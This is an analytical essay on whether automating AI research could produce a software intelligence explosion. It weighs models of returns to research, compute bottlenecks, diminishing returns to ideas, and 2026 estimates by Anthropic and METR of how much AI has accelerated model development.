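OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less computing to train, although it was the more capable model. If so, ability depends on more than the size of the training run.

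GPT-5 could reason at length before answering, which GPT-4.5 had not been trained to do. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that moving from conventional models to reasoning models is equivalent to about a tenfold increase in the computing used for initial training. None of the estimates of progress up to 2023 include this gain. If computing grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

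This is evidence for better methods, but some of the computing has moved outside the training runs being compared. Reasoning models use much more computing each time they answer a question, and the final training run doesn't include the experiments developers ran to get the method working. GPT-5 also took an enormous amount of computing by the standards of a few years earlier. OpenAI used a huge cluster to train GPT-6 Astra, so it evidently still finds that its better methods work best on very large machines.

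## What limits progress beyond human level

If the best methods still need huge clusters once machines can do AI research themselves, progress beyond human level can't go much faster than people can build chips and power plants. If better software is enough, superintelligence could follow human-level AI quickly, on computers that companies already own.

### Bostrom's argument from human level

In 1998 Bostrom argued that superintelligence would become feasible soon after human-level AI. His simplest reason, which is also the basis for weak superintelligence, was that chips would keep getting faster even if the software stayed the same. If chip speed doubled every eighteen months, a human-level AI would run ten times faster after five years (log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings) and a thousand times faster after fifteen.

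This assumes that faster hardware means faster thinking. Since about 2005, chipmakers have mostly put more processors on each chip rather than making each one much faster. More processors speed up a mind only if it can split its thinking among them. Otherwise they just run more copies of it at the old speed. Bostrom also doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond fifteen years, which is how long the thousandfold speed-up takes.

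The wait would be shorter if the AIs designed the chips. Suppose each doubling of chip speed takes eighteen months of the designers' thinking time. Once the designers run on the latest chips, the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and ten doublings take three years. But faster thinking doesn't speed up manufacturing, and if that accounts for six of the original eighteen months, ten doublings take seven years.

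Bostrom's point about copying skills is sound, but copying only brings every AI up to the level of the best one in each field, without raising that level. He hoped that engineers might combine the best parts of several AIs, but said this would depend on how the AIs were built. He also expected funding to rise sharply, because improvements would be worth much more once AI reached human level.

His remaining reason was that AIs would help build better AIs, which would help build still better ones. This is Good's intelligence explosion, and like Good, he didn't say how strong the feedback would be.

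### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's 2014 book gives the feedback a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so it is high when a lot of effort produces a small gain.

At first, people supply nearly all the effort that goes into improving the system. Bostrom calls the point at which the system becomes the main source of its own improvement the "crossover". After that, a system that becomes twice as intelligent might supply twice the effort. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, hasn't changed, the system then improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance has also doubled, the system improves at the same rate as before, and if it has quadrupled,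 half as fast.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around human level, for example because programmers were missing a single insight or because there was a hardware overhang. The formula can't be used to estimate how likely these possibilities are, because intelligence has no agreed unit. In chess, every tenfold increase in computing adds roughly 200 rating points, so each further 200 points takes ten times as much computing. The same increase lets a program examine ten times as many positions per second, so by that measure improvement doesn't get harder. Later writers have therefore mostly replaced intelligence with something they can measure, such as how much computing a program needs to do a given job.

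### The software intelligence explosion

Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that AI systems able to do all the work of AI research could set off a runaway feedback loop, even without more chips. Whether this happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose a fixed stock of chips runs AI researchers. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but with twice as many researchers, it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 / 2 = 0.71 times as long as the one before, and if r is 0.5, it takes 4 / 2 = 2 times as long.

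If the first doubling takes a year, these are the times in months:

| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 24 | 12 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| 3rd | 48 | 12 | 9.5 | 6 |
| 4th | 96 | 12 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 5th | 192 | 12 | 7.6 | 3 |
| All five | 31 years | 5 years | 4 years | under 3 years |

Growth speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below. But an r of 1.2 would save only one year in five over the first few doublings, which is too little to call an "explosion".

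With r at 2, the table implies infinitely many doublings within three and a half years. That is impossible, so software would reach some limit first. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden therefore include the distance to that limit in their model, along with r and the initial boost from automating research. They think an explosion would probably produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, but put the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at only about 20%.

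Estimates of r are rough. On a steady growth path, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that both have tripled each year, which puts r at exactly 1. They also list other published rates for efficiency. If research effort triples each year, those rates give:

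- 1.5-fold a year, for training small models: r ≈ 0.4
- 2.5-fold, for training the largest models: r ≈ 0.8
- 3.5-fold, for all improvements in method together: r ≈ 1.1
- 10-fold, a newer estimate for all improvements together: r ≈ 2.1

So we can't tell from the published figures whether r is above or below 1. The figures also come from years in which research teams grew gradually. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a paper by Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft says that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. That many researchers would often duplicate each other's work, and nobody knows how much this would lower r.

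### Thorstad and the cost of new ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis have far too little evidence for so extraordinary a claim. Machines would have to keep improving at an accelerating rate for a long time, but in most fields good ideas get harder to find. His best-known example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, that physics limits hardware, and that performance often grows much more slowly than the resources put into it.

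The chip figures support his argument less than they seem to. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled about every two years, or 21 times in all, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Ideas became much harder to find, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of density, so r was about 5. If chips could have done the research themselves, progress would have sped up. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough to push r below 1.

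However, chip designers also had better factories and instruments every year, so crediting their effort with all of the progress makes r too high. Density is also not a measure of intelligence. Thorstad's strongest point is about duration, because r can fall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code already reaches 50% of the chip's maximum performance, research can at most double its performance. They expect some "growth spurts" that stop when the easy parts of a job run out.

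Supporters can reasonably reply that superintelligence doesn't require endless acceleration, and that a few years of it might be enough. But nobody knows how many doublings of efficiency separate a human-level machine from one that meets Bostrom's definition.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked for diminishing returns in AI itself. According to Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it takes more resources than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, for the same reason that the chip figures don't.

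### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers use much of their computing power for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this kind of problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones, and very high for two brands of petrol. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output.

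Suppose thinking and computing start out equally important to research. The amount of thinking then grows a million-fold while computing stays fixed. The standard formula gives these increases in research effort:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort multiplies by |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 250,000 |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If companies can easily replace thinking with computing, they should have responded by buying a lot more computing per researcher. They did, which gave an estimate of 2.58.

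Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption to reflect the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than just computing in general. Because the largest models grew so quickly, such an experiment became more expensive even though each operation became cheaper. The resulting estimate of the elasticity was −0.10. Elasticities can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more thinking doesn't help without more experiments, and vice versa.

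If the elasticity is 2.58, an explosion on fixed hardware is plausible. If it is near zero, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find so fast that even a fixed staff of human researchers would cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, and it contradicts nearly everything known about research.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the amount of research computing is mostly a guess. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. If the true share was constant but not a third, the results would not be affected, but if it changed over time, both results could be wrong.

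Eth and Davidson think there are ways around the bottleneck, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need. This works if the models stay at the same level of capability. If researchers use the freed computing power to build more capable models, a full-sized experiment takes as much of the hardware as before. Researchers could instead run small experiments and extrapolate. If results from models a thousand times smaller were reliable, the same computers could run a thousand times as many experiments. But small experiments can mislead, as they would have with the transformer.

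Some methods also help only on machines larger than anyone has yet, so automated researchers might find excellent algorithms and be unable to benefit from them. A less discouraging possibility, which Cunningham and colleagues raise, is that developers found methods that suit ever larger machines because they kept getting larger machines. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for other methods.

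Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic. According to Noahpinion, he argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI suddenly became so good at, because both reward persistence and have plenty of easy discoveries left. But a computer can often check a proof in minutes, while testing an idea about training may require a training run.

### Tasks that only people can do, and problems outside the laboratory

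People can also limit progress. If they have to do 10% of the research and can't do it any faster, even instant AI work on the rest makes research only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this limit into a model of AI progress. Better software can get more work out of each chip and can take over tasks that only people could do before. When all the tasks are necessary, running more copies of an AI is a poor substitute for an AI that can do the tasks still left to people. The model leaves out the computing that experiments need, so it can't show that an intelligence explosion would happen.

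*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without encountering them, and that encountering most problems takes slow, expensive contact with the real world. An AI in a data centre could practise designing AI all day, but it would have little opportunity to learn how a hospital or a peace negotiation works. It might become superhuman at AI research without coming close to meeting Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest.

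Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between narrow and broad capabilities, and they think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They also point out that a narrow acceleration could lead to a broad one. The AI researchers might discover a method that learns from far fewer examples, which would make it possible to learn a lot from a little experience of hospitals.

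### AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, with people supervising only the general direction. The figure for March was 1%, according to InfoCom. Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast, though Claude also helps people with much of the rest.

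In a public risk report that month, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put the speed-up just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

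METR published its own estimate on 5 November, after eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

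METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far, but nobody else can check it properly. It says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Its main estimate, that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

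Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Those using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

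Even if the staff were right about the 12-fold gain, research as a whole would speed up by less. Economists often measure an input's contribution by its share of costs. A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. On that basis, a 12-fold gain in labour would raise research effort by 12^(1/3), or 2.3 times. That is close to METR's estimate, but a smaller gain and a larger share for labour would fit equally well.

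### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A company can double its pace of AI progress without starting an intelligence explosion. AI might give researchers a large boost that then levels off, or the pace might depend on a continuing supply of new chips. Progress can keep accelerating on fixed hardware only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to make the next one come sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, with r at 1, each point gained on the ECI has to increase research effort by about 15%. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and together those points have to double research effort.

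They compare this with the record since February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is self-reported and very likely too high. But the productivity gain per point seems to be rising. If the staff's reported productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and the newer internal model, and research effort rose with it, the loop would have passed the threshold unless the newer model was more than about five points ahead of Mythos 5.

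Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger. Much of this difference could come from estimates of how much AI speeds people up. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains are closer to the truth than Anthropic's estimate of four times, the calculation that gave 1.8 gives 3.6 to 7.3 instead, which overlaps with Naam's range.

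In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests exaggerate progress because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He relies mostly on OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI on real research. He looks at the length of task, measured in human working time, that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts had predicted. However, OpenAI collected the data itself, and four months is a short period from which to judge a trend.

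Naam and METR may both be right. They studied different companies, and METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". If the acceleration is narrow, we would expect fast progress on those tasks and slow progress on messy work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

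None of these measurements directly tests for a software intelligence explosion, because the companies kept adding computing power throughout. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. A direct test would hold computing power fixed and measure how much extra progress more AI labour produced. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI labour in place of people to reduce the cost. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both, though METR's experience with staff surveys is not encouraging.
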